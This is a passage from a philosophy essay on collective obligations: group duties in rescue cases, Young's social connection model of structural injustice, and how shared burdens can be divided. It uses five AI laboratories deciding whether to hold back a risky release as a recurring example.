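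Collins accepts the agency objection. She divides groups into three kinds. Collectives have a shared decision procedure. Coalitions have no such procedure, but their members share a goal and are disposed to work together for it, like everyone in the world who wants to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Combinations have neither a procedure nor a shared goal, like the people who happen to be walking down a street. Collins argues that only collectives can have duties. When people say that a coalition or a combination has a duty, she thinks we should take them to mean that its members have duties to coordinate.

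Björnsson's *Group duties without decision-making procedures* reconstructs Collins's argument that a group can have duties only if it has a decision-making procedure. To fulfil a duty, a group or individual must behave as the duty requires, and the reasons that explain the behaviour must match the reasons that justify it. Collins takes this to mean that the behaviour must result from a decision. Anything that has duties must be able to fulfil one, so it must be able to make decisions, and a group can do that only if it has a procedure. Her main evidence is that requiring the ability to make decisions explains why most adults have duties while babies and dogs don't. Wringe suggests that being able to perform duties reliably explains the difference just as well. Collins replies that people can train a dog to be reliably gentle and can put a table where it reliably harms nobody, though neither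 has duties.

Collins's earlier paper, *Collectives' duties and collectivization duties*, introduced the term "collectivization duty" for an individual's duty to help turn an unorganised group into a collective. Her book widens this duty. If no other group is better placed to act, each member must respond to the others with the aim of either producing the outcome or forming a collective that can. The members have this duty because the outcome is important and the group is able to produce it. Collins therefore holds that unorganised groups can have abilities but not duties.

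Collins divides the rescue into stages. At first the passers-by are a combination, and each should try to get the others to respond, perhaps by shouting. Once they have exchanged glances and stopped, they are a coalition, and each should do her part in the best available plan, assuming that the others will do theirs. If they start deciding together, for example by letting one of them give directions, they become a collective. The group has a duty to free the man only once it is a collective. When two people out of three are enough, Collins holds that two should act and the other should stay out of the way. If it isn't yet clear who should stand back, each should act until enough people are acting.

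Björnsson doubts that duties depend on decisions. He describes a poor woman who finds a stranger's wallet on the next seat and never considers keeping it. She hasn't decided not to steal it, but her honesty still explains why she doesn't. He also asks why strangers who spontaneously form a human chain to reach a swimmer should count as less able to decide than a parliament, whose procedures can take years. Collins replies that the woman may have decided long before what kind of person to be. Collins also says that the human chain produces an outcome, as the weather can, but that a decision has to guide the later conduct of whoever made it, and the strangers have no shared mental life for it to guide.

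That seems right as a description of strangers, but it may not rule out a duty, since Björnsson argues that their separate decisions can already respond to the reasons for the rescue. In most emergencies, though, the dispute makes no difference to what a passer-by should do.

It does matter when each of them knows that the other two will refuse. On Collins's account, each must still do what she reasonably can to show that she would help if the others did. Björnsson thinks it implausible that anyone has a duty to send a pointless signal. Collins accepts that the duty may disappear if sending the signal is any burden, but thinks that otherwise the signal still has a point, because the others then know that the failure is theirs alone.

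Frank Hindriks, a philosopher at Groningen, starts from the individual's lack of control. *The Duty to Join Forces* (Hindriks 2019) argues that in many situations like this one, each person has a duty to approach the others, convince them to contribute, and then join them in a coordinated effort. So a passer-by has a duty even though she can't move the beam alone. Once enough people have joined, the group itself has the duty to prevent the harm, so Hindriks's argument depends on the agency objection being weaker at that point. It plausibly is, because people who have just agreed on a rescue have at least a shared plan.

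He states the conditions for a duty to contribute more exactly in a later paper (Hindriks (2021), in *The problem of insignificant hands*). A person ought to contribute, unless other considerations outweigh this, if and only if:

- her action would raise the probability of the outcome by enough;
- the overall probability of the outcome is high enough;
- she has adequate reason to believe both of these things, and to believe what the outcome is worth and what the action would cost.

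How likely success must be for people to have a duty to act depends on how burdensome the action is and what is at stake. Hindriks imagines people who have searched a shopping centre for an hour, in one case for a child's lost teddy bear and in another for a lost child. The chance of success is now equally small in both cases. They may give up on the bear, but it would be outrageous to stop looking for the child. If too few people are willing to act for success to be likely enough, each may have a duty to get more people to join.

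A passer-by who sees two strangers hurrying past in the rain should therefore call out to them, because a life is at stake and shouting takes almost no effort. If she knows for certain that they would refuse, her shout can't raise the man's chances, and she has no duty to join forces. Unlike Collins, Hindriks doesn't have to find some other value in a signal that can't help. But if all three are certain that the others would refuse, none of them breaches a duty to join forces, yet it is hard to believe that the man's death involves no collective failure.

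### Duties held together

In *Getting Our Act Together*, Anne Schwenkenbecher argues that people can have joint duties without forming a unified agent. She thinks they have such a duty only if no individual can solve the problem alone and acting together is each person's best moral bet given the evidence. Each should then reason from what *we* should do to what *I* should do. One passer-by might think, "The best thing we can do is lift this beam, which takes two of us, and she is at the left end, so I should take the right." Schwenkenbecher also gives a real example. When a woman called Jane fell from her horse during a trail ride, Schwenkenbecher concluded that she herself should look after Jane while another rider, Alice, looked after the horses.

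The agency objection has less force against this view because the people who have the joint duty are agents, each able to reason about it and act on it. Collins objects to a similar view, defended by Olle Blomberg, that taking the group's point of view is still something an individual does. She could work out what her dog ought to do from the dog's point of view, but that wouldn't give the dog a duty. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the dog can't do the reasoning and the passers-by can. But it does show that we-reasoning alone doesn't prove there is a duty beyond those of the individuals.

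Shared duties are harder to attribute to large groups, because people may never meet and their individual contributions may make no discernible difference. In *Massively shared obligations*, Schwenkenbecher argues against ruling out shared obligations in such groups. But the evidence condition is harder to meet. Unlike a passer-by who can see two other people near the beam, someone on another continent may have little reason to think that enough others will act.

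Wringe rejects the agency objection. According to Björnsson, he argued in 2010 that a group can have obligations if it only has the capacity for the properties of a moral agent. On this view, the passers-by already have a duty to free the man, even before they have organised anything, because they could form a plan and act on it. Wringe wants to allow for obligations that fall on humanity as a whole, which has no decision procedure. He also appeals to the experience of rescuers, who feel that their individual duties follow from something *we* ought to do, and who think "we messed up" if they fail. Collins says that in the medical emergencies she has faced, she asked what each person should do. Because such reports conflict, they can't settle much.

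Björnsson thinks that Wringe still has to explain why a mere capacity is enough. An individual usually has no obligation to respond to something if, through no fault of her own, she has no beliefs about it. Each passer-by believes that the man is trapped, but nothing yet connects their beliefs into a belief of the group. Björnsson also describes a version of the beach rescue in which the lifeboat looks leaky and each adult has a child of her own whom she could save by swimming. Nobody can then demand that she risk that child's life by taking the boat instead, and the group's duty to save all the children seems to disappear too. This would be hard to explain if the group had its duty independently of its members.

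His own proposal therefore derives the group's duty from demands on individuals. A group ought to do something if and only if:

- it is morally important that the group does it;
- the group would be sure to do it, in a normal way, if its members cared as morality can demand of them.

Caring about something, in this sense, means being disposed to notice what affects it and to use time, effort or money to make it go better. The phrase "in a normal way" excludes success by luck. If the adults on the beach tried to free a stuck lifeboat by hitting its support with an iron rod, and the noise happened to alert a coastguard vessel they didn't know about, they would have had a duty to try but no duty to succeed.

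The passers-by meet both conditions. If all three had cared enough, they would have gone to see what was wrong, found one another and lifted the beam. This holds even in the original version of the case, in which none of them knows the others are there. It also holds when all three are unwilling, because proper concern would remove their unwillingness. Björnsson answers the agency objection by limiting it to the basic demand to care. Only an agent can be subject to that demand, but a group that isn't an agent can have a duty that derives from such demands.

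This also explains duties that nobody has to think about. The passengers on a small ferry could capsize it by all moving to one side at once, and they ought not to. They fulfil this duty by sitting quietly. It would be strange to say that each of them must organise the others to avoid capsizing it. Collins replies that the passengers do have coordination duties and perform them by sitting still, but this stretches the idea of coordination a long way.

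Björnsson's conditions also limit what duties humanity can have. Freeing the man isn't a duty of humanity, even though he would go free if everyone in the world cared as they should, because only the people on the street would take part. A duty of humanity would need an outcome that involves people everywhere, so addressing climate change is a better candidate. On Collins's view, by contrast, nobody has duties simply as a member of the human race, although people everywhere may have duties to work with others towards important goals.

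Björnsson's account gives little guidance when other people don't care. In his 2014 paper, Alice, Bertha and Claudia live around a lake and paint their boats with a solvent that is killing the fish. The fish will survive only if at least two of the three stop using it. In one variant, each knows that the others will refuse to stop, and that if she stops alone the fish will die even sooner. Björnsson accepts that each may then have good reason to keep using the solvent, even though together they have an obligation to save the fish. This is consistent, and it explains why they share the blame. But Alice still needs to know what to do next, and the duties that Collins and Hindriks describe are more useful for that.

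### When each laboratory waits for the others

The five laboratories are in the same position as Alice, Bertha and Claudia, except that at least three of the laboratories have to hold back. Each laboratory has its own decision procedure and can have its own duties. On Collins's account, the five together have no duty until they set up a procedure that binds them, but each has a duty to organise, as does anyone who can help. Kahn would give the laboratories a further reason to organise. On Kahn's account, people who contribute to a harm must organise because otherwise they will go on helping to create it.

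Hindriks's conditions give a less intuitive result. Suppose each of the other four laboratories independently has a 0.9 chance of releasing. If the fifth holds back, the chance of avoiding the harm rises from 0.4% to 5.2%. If each of the others has a 0.1 chance of releasing instead, the chance of avoiding the harm rises from 94.8% to 99.6%. The increase is about 4.9 percentage points in both cases, so holding back saves the same expected number of lives. But Hindriks also requires the overall probability of avoiding the harm to be high enough, so he could excuse the fifth laboratory in the first case but not the second. He wants to avoid demanding futile sacrifices, but his requirement that the action raise the probability already does that, and it isn't obvious why the overall probability should matter as well.

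On Björnsson's account, the laboratories have a duty to prevent the harm only if proper concern would ensure that enough of them held back. In the lake example, he assumes people who cared would expect the others to contribute too. Neighbours might well expect that of each other, but rival laboratories may not. A laboratory can care a great deal about the harm and still release because it believes the others will release and its own restraint would achieve nothing.

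Suppose that every laboratory is willing to hold back, but only if at least two others do. If all five are releasing, none of them sees two others holding back, so all five continue. If all five are holding back, each sees four others doing so, and again nobody has a reason to change. Both situations are stable, although the laboratories have the same values in each. Other starting points lead to one of these two, provided that each laboratory can see what the rest are doing:

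| Laboratories holding back at first | What happens next |
|---|---|
| None | All five continue to release. |
| One | It sees nobody else holding back and gives up. All five release. |
| Two | Each of the two sees only one other and is inclined to give up. Each of the remaining three sees two and is inclined to join them. The result depends on who moves first. |
| Three or four | The rest join them. All five hold back. |

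A single laboratory that holds back regardless of what the others do therefore won't lead any of them to do the same, because each is waiting for two. If two laboratories publicly commit to holding back and do so, the other three will follow. This assumes that each laboratory keeps to its rule even when its restraint isn't needed to prevent the harm. Once all five are holding back, any two could release without causing the harm, which raises the question of how to divide the burden of restraint.

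Philosophers call a similar problem the Hi-Lo game. Two people both gain by making the same choice, but one shared choice is better for both of them than the other. Suppose two rescuers can free the man by together lifting either of two beams, and lifting the left one would also save his leg. If each expects the other to go right, each does best by going right. Blomberg and Björn Petersson argued in 2023 that the duty to choose the better option belongs irreducibly to the group, because individual duties to do one's part can't account for it. Ludwig, in *Collective Obligations and the Moral Hi-Lo Game*, replies that they haven't made their case. Collins thinks it is enough that both rescuers know which option is better, and know that the other knows. That is plausible for two people looking at the same beams. Laboratories that compete and keep secrets have much less common knowledge, and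 would have to create it.

Exchanging conditional promises isn't enough to create it. If two people each promise "I will if you will", they can keep their promises by both acting or by both doing nothing. Goodin proposed that each should add "I will if (you will if I will)". Each person's original promise satisfies the condition in the other's new one, so both are now committed to acting. The laboratories could get the same effect with a single statement: "We will hold back if at least two other laboratories sign this statement." Everyone can see whether the condition is met, because it concerns signatures rather than future conduct. As soon as three laboratories sign, all three are committed, and if they keep their word the harm doesn't happen. A laboratory that signs takes on no burden unless enough others sign too, but it does take the risk that one of them is lying.

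Hindriks (2023), in *When to Start Saving the Planet?*, objects to using such promises to explain why anyone must act. If the duty to hold back arises only after everyone has exchanged promises, it can't be the reason for making them. He adds that recruiting others takes time, and that on such a view nobody would have to hold back in the meantime. On his alternative, a laboratory may have to start holding back before enough others have agreed, provided there is a good enough prospect that they will. Sean Aas, in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, is stricter about excuses, holding that members of a group aren't excused just because they reasonably believe the others won't do their part. According to Björnsson, Aas requires each member to be prepared to act if she becomes sufficiently certain that the others would.

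A laboratory that is still trying to recruit others also has a practical reason to wait. If the talks fail, it can release the technology later, but it may be unable to take back a release. If three of the five laboratories release the technology during the talks, an agreement will come too late.

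## What do people owe for taking part in a harmful system?

The five laboratories have investors, suppliers and customers who will never take part in talks about holding back. These people follow the law and intend no harm, and none of them could stop a release. The political theorist Iris Marion Young asked what people in this position owe, using the clothing industry as her main example.

### From the factory to the shop

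In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) describes the sweatshops that make much of the clothing sold in rich countries. Most of the workers are female, and many are as young as 13 or 14. In busy seasons they typically work 10 to 16 hours a day. Employers often pay far less than the legal minimum, fire workers who fall ill, and threaten those who try to form a union. The workers' wages generally make up a small part of the retail price, often less than 6%.

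A long chain of contracts separates these workers from the people who wear the clothes. The American retailer J.C. Penney, for example, bought clothes through an American importer, which passed its specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a local contractor, who used several factories, which also gave work to people sewing at home. Young takes this example from the economists Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman, who found that J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Nordstrom had over 50,000 contractors and subcontractors, and Disney licensed products in over 30,000 factories.

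Almost everyone in the supply chain has an excuse. A factory owner close to insolvency may lose orders if they raise wages. A poor country that enforces its labour laws may lose investment to another poor country that doesn't. The retailer often has no legal responsibility for factories it doesn't own, and the shopper has never heard of them. Young rejects some of these excuses. She thinks courts should punish owners who break labour law, and American governments have no excuse for failing to enforce it. But punishing one owner doesn't relieve the pressure on others to cut costs.

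Young defines a structural injustice as a situation in which many people and institutions, acting together within accepted rules, put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others power over them or abundant resources. Nobody has to intend this result. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young 2003) gives the example of Sandy, a single mother of two who has to leave her flat because a developer plans to convert the building. She works in a suburban shopping mall, two bus rides away. Her landlord, the developer and other tenants may all act lawfully, yet she may still be unable to find a home she can afford within reach of her job.

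### The social connection model

Young contrasts two ways of assigning responsibility. In the liability model, one looks for the agent whose action caused the harm, checks that the agent acted voluntarily and with adequate knowledge, and then blames or punishes the agent or demands compensation. In her social connection model, everyone who contributes by their actions to the processes behind a structural injustice shares responsibility for changing them. She wants to keep the liability model for people such as the thugs who beat workers, and to add the social connection model for everyone else. She distinguishes it by five features:

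- It doesn't isolate the guilty. Convicting a factory manager of a crime does not release the retailer or the shopper from responsibility.
- It judges background conditions. A court treats a crime as a departure from an acceptable normal state, whereas Young wants people to question what is normal, such as retailers' habit of giving more money and attention to advertising than to the people who make the clothes.
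- It looks forward more than backward. An oil spill is over by the time a court awards damages, but sweatshops carry on. Young expects that for every factory that closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere.
- The responsibility is shared. Each person is partly responsible for the outcome, but nobody can isolate the part that each has played.
- People can meet the responsibility only through collective action. One shopper who stops buying the clothes won't change conditions in the factory, so she has to join others in trying to change the rules.

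Young argues that the workers share this responsibility too, because they have the strongest interest in ending sweatshops and know them best. She cites research suggesting that employers' schemes for monitoring factories are often useless or harmful when they don't properly involve the workers. She adds that workers who aren't free to organise can act only with support from others.

Sharing responsibility doesn't mean having an equal amount of it. Young left open in 2005 how it should differ from person to person, and began to answer in the 2006 version of *Responsibility and Global Justice*. Zheng (2018), in *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, summarises the four guides that Young eventually proposed:

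- Power: agents able to alter the harmful processes should try to do so.
- Privilege: people who benefit from the processes but can't alter them should change their own habits and support others' efforts.
- Interest: victims should publicise their situation and organise around it.
- Collective ability: people in existing organisations should try to direct the members towards action.

In the clothing industry, a large retailer has power, a shopper in a rich country has privilege, and a seamstress has an interest in change. A union, a university or a city has collective ability. In April 2003, for example, Milwaukee's city council voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met several labour rights conditions.

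### Responsibility without blame

Young leaves blame out partly because people who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to blame, which is easy when many others are involved. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that this excuses people who do nothing. She thinks that someone who ought to work against sweatshops this year and doesn't is guilty of neglecting their responsibility once the year has passed. If the duty always concerned only the future, that person could neglect it every year and never be at fault.

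Jude Browne, a political theorist at Cambridge, argues in *What Is Structural Injustice?* (edited by Browne and McKeown, 2024) that Nussbaum has overlooked the political character of Young's idea, and that guilt on such a scale would make politics impossible. This is a good reason not to spend much time blaming shoppers, but a retailer that has ignored the problem for twenty years may still have done wrong.

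One can accept Nussbaum's point without giving up Young's model. A shopper who isn't to blame for the existence of sweatshops can still be to blame for never doing anything about them. Young allows something close to this, since she distinguishes blaming people from criticising them and holding them accountable. Zheng points out that Young doesn't explain the difference, and offers a way to draw it in *Moral Criticism and Structural Injustice*. Summative criticism gives a final verdict on how someone has performed, like a mark in an exam. Formative criticism aims only to help someone do better, like comments on a draft. A shopper can deserve formative criticism long before she deserves a negative verdict.

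The political philosopher Darrel Moellendorf thinks bringing blame back creates a problem for the victims. He argues in *Economic contagion and a pro-poor social epidemiology* (2021) that if people who don't act on their responsibility are blameworthy, then so are oppressed workers who don't resist, but if they aren't blameworthy, the responsibility has no force. But people can have a responsibility and also a good excuse for not acting on it. A worker whose employer may have her beaten for joining a union has a much better excuse than the retailer's chief executive. Moellendorf also doubts that telling victims they are responsible will motivate any who aren't already moved by self-interest. He is probably right, but including them also gives reformers a reason to work with them instead of deciding for them.

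Others dispute Young's claim that leaving out blame makes people more willing to act. Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, argues that Young's model is less realistic and effective than she intended because it neglects the part emotions play in moral life. Hayward, in *Responsibility and ignorance*, argues that privileged people have motives for remaining ignorant of racial injustice. On this view, changing how they think about their responsibilities isn't enough, and disruptive politics is needed to interrupt their ignorance. If that also holds for the clothing industry, leaflets outside a shop may achieve less than a protest that closes it for the day.

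### Can one separate the past from the future?

Goodin and Barry, in *Responsibility for Structural Injustice*, reject Young's contrast between individual responsibility for past injustice and collective responsibility for preventing future injustice. Young's text gives them some support. She says that both of her models look backward and forward and that they differ in emphasis. She also assigns people the task of preventing injustice because they contribute to it, which is a fact about what they have done and are still doing. A retailer that has profited from sweatshops for decades may owe its former workers compensation and its present workers reform.

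Ordinary liability may also reach further than Young thought. Christian Barry and Kate Macdonald imagine ten people pushing a rock down a hill onto a car, though any five could have done it. No single person was needed, but all ten can be liable for the damage. Browne replies that Young's version of liability already covers them, since they acted together and damaged a particular car.

Andrea Sangiovanni gives a harder case, adapted from Parfit's torturers. A man is attached to a torture machine with fifty million switches. No single switch makes a noticeable difference to his pain, but together they cause agony. Each switch also turns on the lights in someone's house, so people can't light their homes without adding to the current unless they organise to rewire the network. Sangiovanni argues that people who know about the effects and have reasonable alternatives show an objectionable disregard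 for the victim if they carry on, and he thinks liability covers such cases.

Browne replies that the switches are too directly connected to the man. Everyone can tell who adds current to the machine and how to stop it, but nobody can trace Sandy's situation to particular tenants and buyers in the same way. Yet Sangiovanni's case is closer to Young's than Browne's reply suggests, because in both cases people can end the harm only by organising. The householders do wrong by failing to get the network rewired, not by turning on a lamp. So even if Sangiovanni is right to hold them liable, they are liable for neglecting the kind of task Young describes.

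Goodin and Barry keep one of Young's less developed ideas, that people ought to oppose structural injustice openly even when they will probably fail. This conflicts with Hindriks's view that a person ought to contribute only if her action raises the probability of success enough. The disagreement matters a great deal here, since a single shopper almost never makes that much difference.

### What counts as a connection?

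Young's model applies to everyone who contributes, but it isn't obvious who does. Moellendorf tests several definitions of a contributor on the financial crisis that began with American mortgages in 2007. The World Bank expected the crisis to leave about 64 million more people living on less than $1.25 a day by the end of 2010. Counting only people who follow an institution's rules leaves out homeowners who stopped paying their mortgages, although defaults helped cause the crisis. Counting everyone who responds to the rules in any way includes workers who strike for better conditions, which seems absurd. Moellendorf therefore counts everyone who acts in relation to a role assigned by institutions, except people trying to change how those institutions work.

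That definition still covers a poor farmer who sells his crop on the world market and loses his income in the crash. Moellendorf suggests giving the responsibility to those who benefit from an injustice, even if they did nothing wrong. He cites economist Emmanuel Saez's estimate that the richest 1% of Americans received 91% of the gains from growth between 2009 and 2012. His approach picks out people with money and political influence, but it can miss some who ought to act, such as a bank that lost money in the crash but may still be able to change how it lends.

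Maeve McKeown, a political theorist at Groningen, has also tried to clarify the connection. In a 2018 paper that Browne quotes, she says that a person who makes no significant contribution to a structure still reproduces it by acting within it. This fits Sandy's case, because every tenant helps keep the rental market going. However, it connects Sandy to the housing market in the same way it connects her landlord.

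McKeown's chapter in Browne and McKeown's collection addresses this. She criticises theories of structural injustice, including Young's, that focus on how everybody reproduces structures, because they don't explain who has power or an interest in keeping things as they are. A landlord's power to evict a tenant exists before the two of them ever meet, since property law and the courts support it. She distinguishes three types of structural injustice:

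| Type | Could anyone foresee it? | Could powerful agents remedy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | No | No |
| Avoidable | Yes | Yes, but they fail to |
| Deliberate | Yes | Yes, but they keep it going because they benefit |

Her approach also suggests what people without much power can do. Following Thomas Wartenberg, she points out that powerful agents depend on others' cooperation. Grades give teachers power over students only because parents, universities and employers take them seriously. People with little power can therefore ask those others to stop cooperating. They can also build a rival power, such as a trade union, or create an alternative, such as public housing, which would make a landlord's threat of eviction less frightening.

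### A duty too wide to guide anyone

Most people take part in many harmful processes, and Young admits that expecting them to work on all of these would be asking too much. Zheng adds that Young's four guides don't indicate how much time, effort or money anyone should give, and that the same person may be a victim of one injustice and benefit from another.

McKeown replies in *Individuals as Agents of Justice* that the responsibility is obligatory, but that people may decide how to carry it out. An individual can't redistribute wealth across the world or calculate how each purchase affects the global economy, but she can join others in pressing the governments, companies and charities that have the capacity to act. This makes the demand manageable, but it also makes it hard to tell when someone has done too little. A shopper who signs one petition in ten years could say that she chose to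 meet her responsibility that way.

Robin Zheng tries to narrow the duty by attaching it to social roles. A role, such as teacher or parent, is a set of expectations that other people have of someone because of their relationships and maintain with rewards and penalties. Each person also has a "role-ideal", her own idea of how to perform the role well. Zheng argues that social structures consist of people performing their roles, so someone who changes how she performs hers changes a small piece of the structure, whether or not this has any further effect. Everyone already has a duty to perform their roles well, and Zheng thinks this includes asking whether the way they perform them adds to injustice.

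One of Zheng's examples is a university dean who wants to make reforms but has little room to. If professors sign an open letter, students protest and former students write in, each acting in their own role, the dean can go further. Another example is the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones, who enrolled her daughter in a Brooklyn school where most of the children were poor. Hannah-Jones knew that one family could not transform a segregated school, but she had seen as a reporter that officials were less likely to neglect a school with even a handful of middle-class families.

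Zheng gives people somewhere to start, which Young's guides often don't. A buyer for a clothing retailer can ask whether her delivery deadlines force factories to work through the night, without having to take on the whole of global capitalism. But another buyer may sincerely believe that a good buyer gets the lowest price. Zheng accepts that her theory can't settle which of them is right, and says this isn't the job of a theory of responsibility. She thinks that under her theory both buyers are at least obliged to have the argument.

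The political theorist Mara Marin is more interested in acts that break with what others expect. In *Structural Responsibility*, she criticises the current debate for treating structures only as constraints on action. In her chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, she discusses Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama. Many white Southerners saw a woman breaking the rules, but Marin argues that the act succeeded as resistance because another public formed around it and saw it as a demand for equality. If so, the buyer can't know in advance whether refusing an order will change anything, because that depends partly on how other people interpret the refusal.

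### Acting before the harm

Kahn (2019), in *Injustice and collectivization in world politics*, gives a different reason for the duty. People who are likely to contribute to a structural injustice have a precautionary duty now to prevent themselves from doing so. They usually can't avoid contributing on their own, so they must respond to one another with the aim of forming a group that can end the injustice. Kahn takes this second duty from Collins.

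This makes several of the earlier problems easier. Nobody has to measure how much a shopper has contributed, because the question is whether she is likely to contribute in the future. Kahn can also accept Nussbaum's point, since a person who does nothing breaches a duty she already has and can be blamed for that. Because individuals hold the duty, Kahn doesn't have to claim that an unorganised crowd of shoppers has one.

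Kahn's argument is most useful for a harm that hasn't happened yet, because it lets people identify, before there are any victims, who must act. But it is strongest for people who can't avoid contributing. Someone who needs clothes can't easily leave the clothing industry, whereas a laboratory can decide not to release its technology. A laboratory that does this avoids contributing, so it isn't clear that Kahn's argument still requires it to organise the other laboratories. That duty would need a further reason, such as the laboratory being well placed to persuade them.

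Vafa Ghazavi proposes "systems justice". He argues that theories of responsibility pay too much attention to individual acts and too little to how a whole system behaves over time. Small changes can reinforce one another through feedback, so a few people who set an example may eventually change what everyone considers normal. He mentions that around 300,000 people in England boycotted sugar in about the 1790s as part of the campaign against slavery. He wants people to question a system's goals as well as its rules. For example, a retailer that judges its buyers only by the prices they obtain will keep putting the same pressure on factories, even if it adopts a code of conduct.

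Ghazavi accepts that nobody can predict how a complex system will develop, so he wants institutions to keep looking for harms, try out remedies and revise them. Institutions can do this if someone collects the evidence and someone has the power to change the rules in response. But he says that people must tolerate some uncertainty about who should do what, which is the question a retailer or a regulator most needs answered. Feedback can also discourage improvements. If one factory raises wages and goes bankrupt, the others learn not to copy it.

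### Applying the model to technology

Browne's *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* applies Young's ideas to artificial intelligence and reproductive technology. One example is egg freezing, which some multinational companies offer as an employee benefit. A woman who wants children later may welcome the offer, and a clinic may treat her well. But if many employers offer it, women may come under pressure to postpone having children, and employers may feel less need to make careers compatible with family life, though nobody in particular would be liable for this.

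Britain has an independent regulator for fertility treatment, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, but in Browne's view its remit is limited to liability. It can check whether a clinic is competent, but that won't reveal what happens to working life when thousands of women use the clinics. Young relied mostly on citizens' movements to expose such effects. Browne puts more weight on the state's power to coordinate, and on public bodies in which ordinary citizens consider a technology's possible structural effects and recommend policies. The model is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which discussed the country's abortion ban before it was repealed. Browne's approach turns a responsibility that everyone shares into a task for a particular body, which makes it much easier to see whether anyone is carrying it out.

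In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eva Buddeberg compares the people who prepare data for AI systems with the sweatshop workers Young discusses. Buddeberg draws on fieldwork by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant. Many of these data workers are in East Africa and South-East Asia. They work very long hours on short contracts, under constant surveillance, for pay at or below what they need to live on. Companies can easily move the work elsewhere because it needs little infrastructure.

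Buddeberg also notes differences between AI and clothing. Few people who use AI know how much human labour goes into it, and companies deliberately conceal this. People in rich countries can buy fewer clothes, but they can hardly avoid AI, so a boycott is less realistic. The companies also control platforms on which the public would have to discuss the problem. Buddeberg therefore looks to alliances of workers across countries, supported by citizens who press for stricter regulation. Like Goodin and Barry, she denies that the duty depends only or mainly on the likelihood of success, partly because collective action keeps people aware of the injustice.

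Buddeberg combines Young's model with the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea of co-responsibility. Apel held that all people who can give and ask for reasons are jointly responsible for discovering problems, discussing them, and making sure that someone is assigned to solve them. Unlike Young's model, Apel's idea applies before anyone knows that an injustice exists. It resembles the position of Jiang and Naumov's conference chair, who is responsible if nobody is assigned to review a paper. But Apel gives the task to everyone rather than to one chair, so each person can again wait for somebody else to begin. Apel answers that people can set up institutions to do this, and Buddeberg mentions the European AI Office as an example.

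### A risk to everyone

Buddeberg extends shared responsibility beyond injustice to the physical threats from AI, including its use in war. It isn't clear that Young's model can extend that far. By her definition, structural injustice leaves some people dominated or deprived while others gain power or resources. If a technology threatened to kill everyone, including its makers, the outcome would not benefit one group at another's expense.

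The philosopher Jonathan Wolff argues in Browne and McKeown's collection that a structure can cause harm without causing injustice. He thinks injustice requires a social structure, something that keeps it in place, a significant harm or risk to a group, and a reason for regarding that harm as unjust. A dangerous race between laboratories could easily meet the first three conditions, if "a group" can include everybody, but whether it meets the fourth is an open question.

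It often will. A danger that reaches everyone doesn't affect everyone equally. The financial crisis began with American mortgages, but in 2009 the money that migrants sent home to developing countries fell by about 6%, and net private investment there was nearly 70% below its peak. Even if a disaster would kill rich and poor alike, a few people may be imposing the risk on billions who have no say and will receive little of the profit. That looks like domination in Young's sense.

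Suppose, though, that everyone had voted for the technology and would share the profits equally. There would be little or no injustice, but people would still have a strong reason to prevent the disaster, so injustice can't be the whole basis of the duty. Kahn's precautionary argument could be adapted to explain the rest, because the idea that people should avoid contributing to a serious harm doesn't depend on some of them gaining while others lose.

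Young's guides also work less well for a risk of this kind. Power and collective ability still identify particular agents, but interest doesn't, because everyone has an interest in preventing the disaster, including people who haven't been born and can't organise. Sweatshop workers can describe what is wrong in the factory, but no one can give a similar account of a catastrophe before it happens. Ghazavi's method of finding harms and correcting them is no use if the first harm is irreversible.

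The model adds little for the five laboratories themselves, because they are few, each can know what it is releasing, and McKeown would presumably call the harm avoidable. It is more useful for the people around them, such as investors. An investor can't stop a release by selling her shares, since someone else will buy them. But she can join other investors in refusing new money to any laboratory that won't sign the conditional statement to hold back. If a laboratory can't raise the money elsewhere, it has a reason to sign.

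## How can a shared duty be divided?

If all five laboratories sign the conditional statement, all five have to hold back. Two could safely release instead, but nothing determines which two. There are ten possible pairs, and each laboratory has a reason to prefer the four that include it.

In *So What's My Part?*, Schulz (2023) argues that nearly every collective duty leaves a choice like this open. His example is a student climate society that has a duty to organise a protest. Its members have to get permission from the authorities, run a social media campaign and paint a banner. If three members take one job each, they can divide the jobs in six ways, and there are more ways if one member does two jobs. The protest goes ahead in every case, so a member who knows only that "we" have to organise it doesn't know which job to do.

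Schulz compares dividing a shared duty to sharing a birthday cake. If ten guests together have a claim to the whole cake, each guest has a claim to a tenth of it only if they should share it equally. They could instead give the hungriest guests the biggest slices, or draw lots. Likewise, working out anyone's share of a shared duty requires a distribution rule, and that rule needs its own defence.

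Schulz thinks philosophers have neglected the question of how to divide a shared duty. Collins, for example, holds that members must use their roles to get their group to adopt a division of labour sufficient to fulfil its duty. But Schulz points out that several divisions may be sufficient, and that Collins doesn't explain how to choose between them. Schwenkenbecher treats fairness as secondary, because an unfair division needn't cancel the duty. She allows that someone may give less towards a colleague's leaving present if others don't pay their fair share, but is less willing to allow this when a life is at stake. Fairness does seem secondary in emergencies. Two people lifting a beam off a trapped man shouldn't stop to argue about who has the heavier end. But reducing the risks of a new technology can take years, so there is time to argue about shares, and people who think theirs is unfair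 may stop contributing.

An organisation can decide in advance how to divide a shared duty. When a lifeboat crew see someone drowning, they go to their usual positions. Bystanders who find the same boat first have to work out who steers and who pulls the swimmer aboard. Schulz notes that the crew's organisation faced the same question earlier, when it assigned the positions.

Some burdens can't be divided evenly. If three of five laboratories must each hold back a release, the five can't each hold back three-fifths of one instead. They could draw lots, which would give each a three in five chance of having to hold back. They could also share the cost. If holding back costs a laboratory 1 unit, the three lose 3 units altogether, or 0.6 for each of the five. The two that release can pay 0.6 each, which gives 0.4 to each of the other three, so all five bear a cost of 0.6. Payments therefore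 allow the group to use one rule to choose who acts and another to divide the cost.

### Miller's six connections

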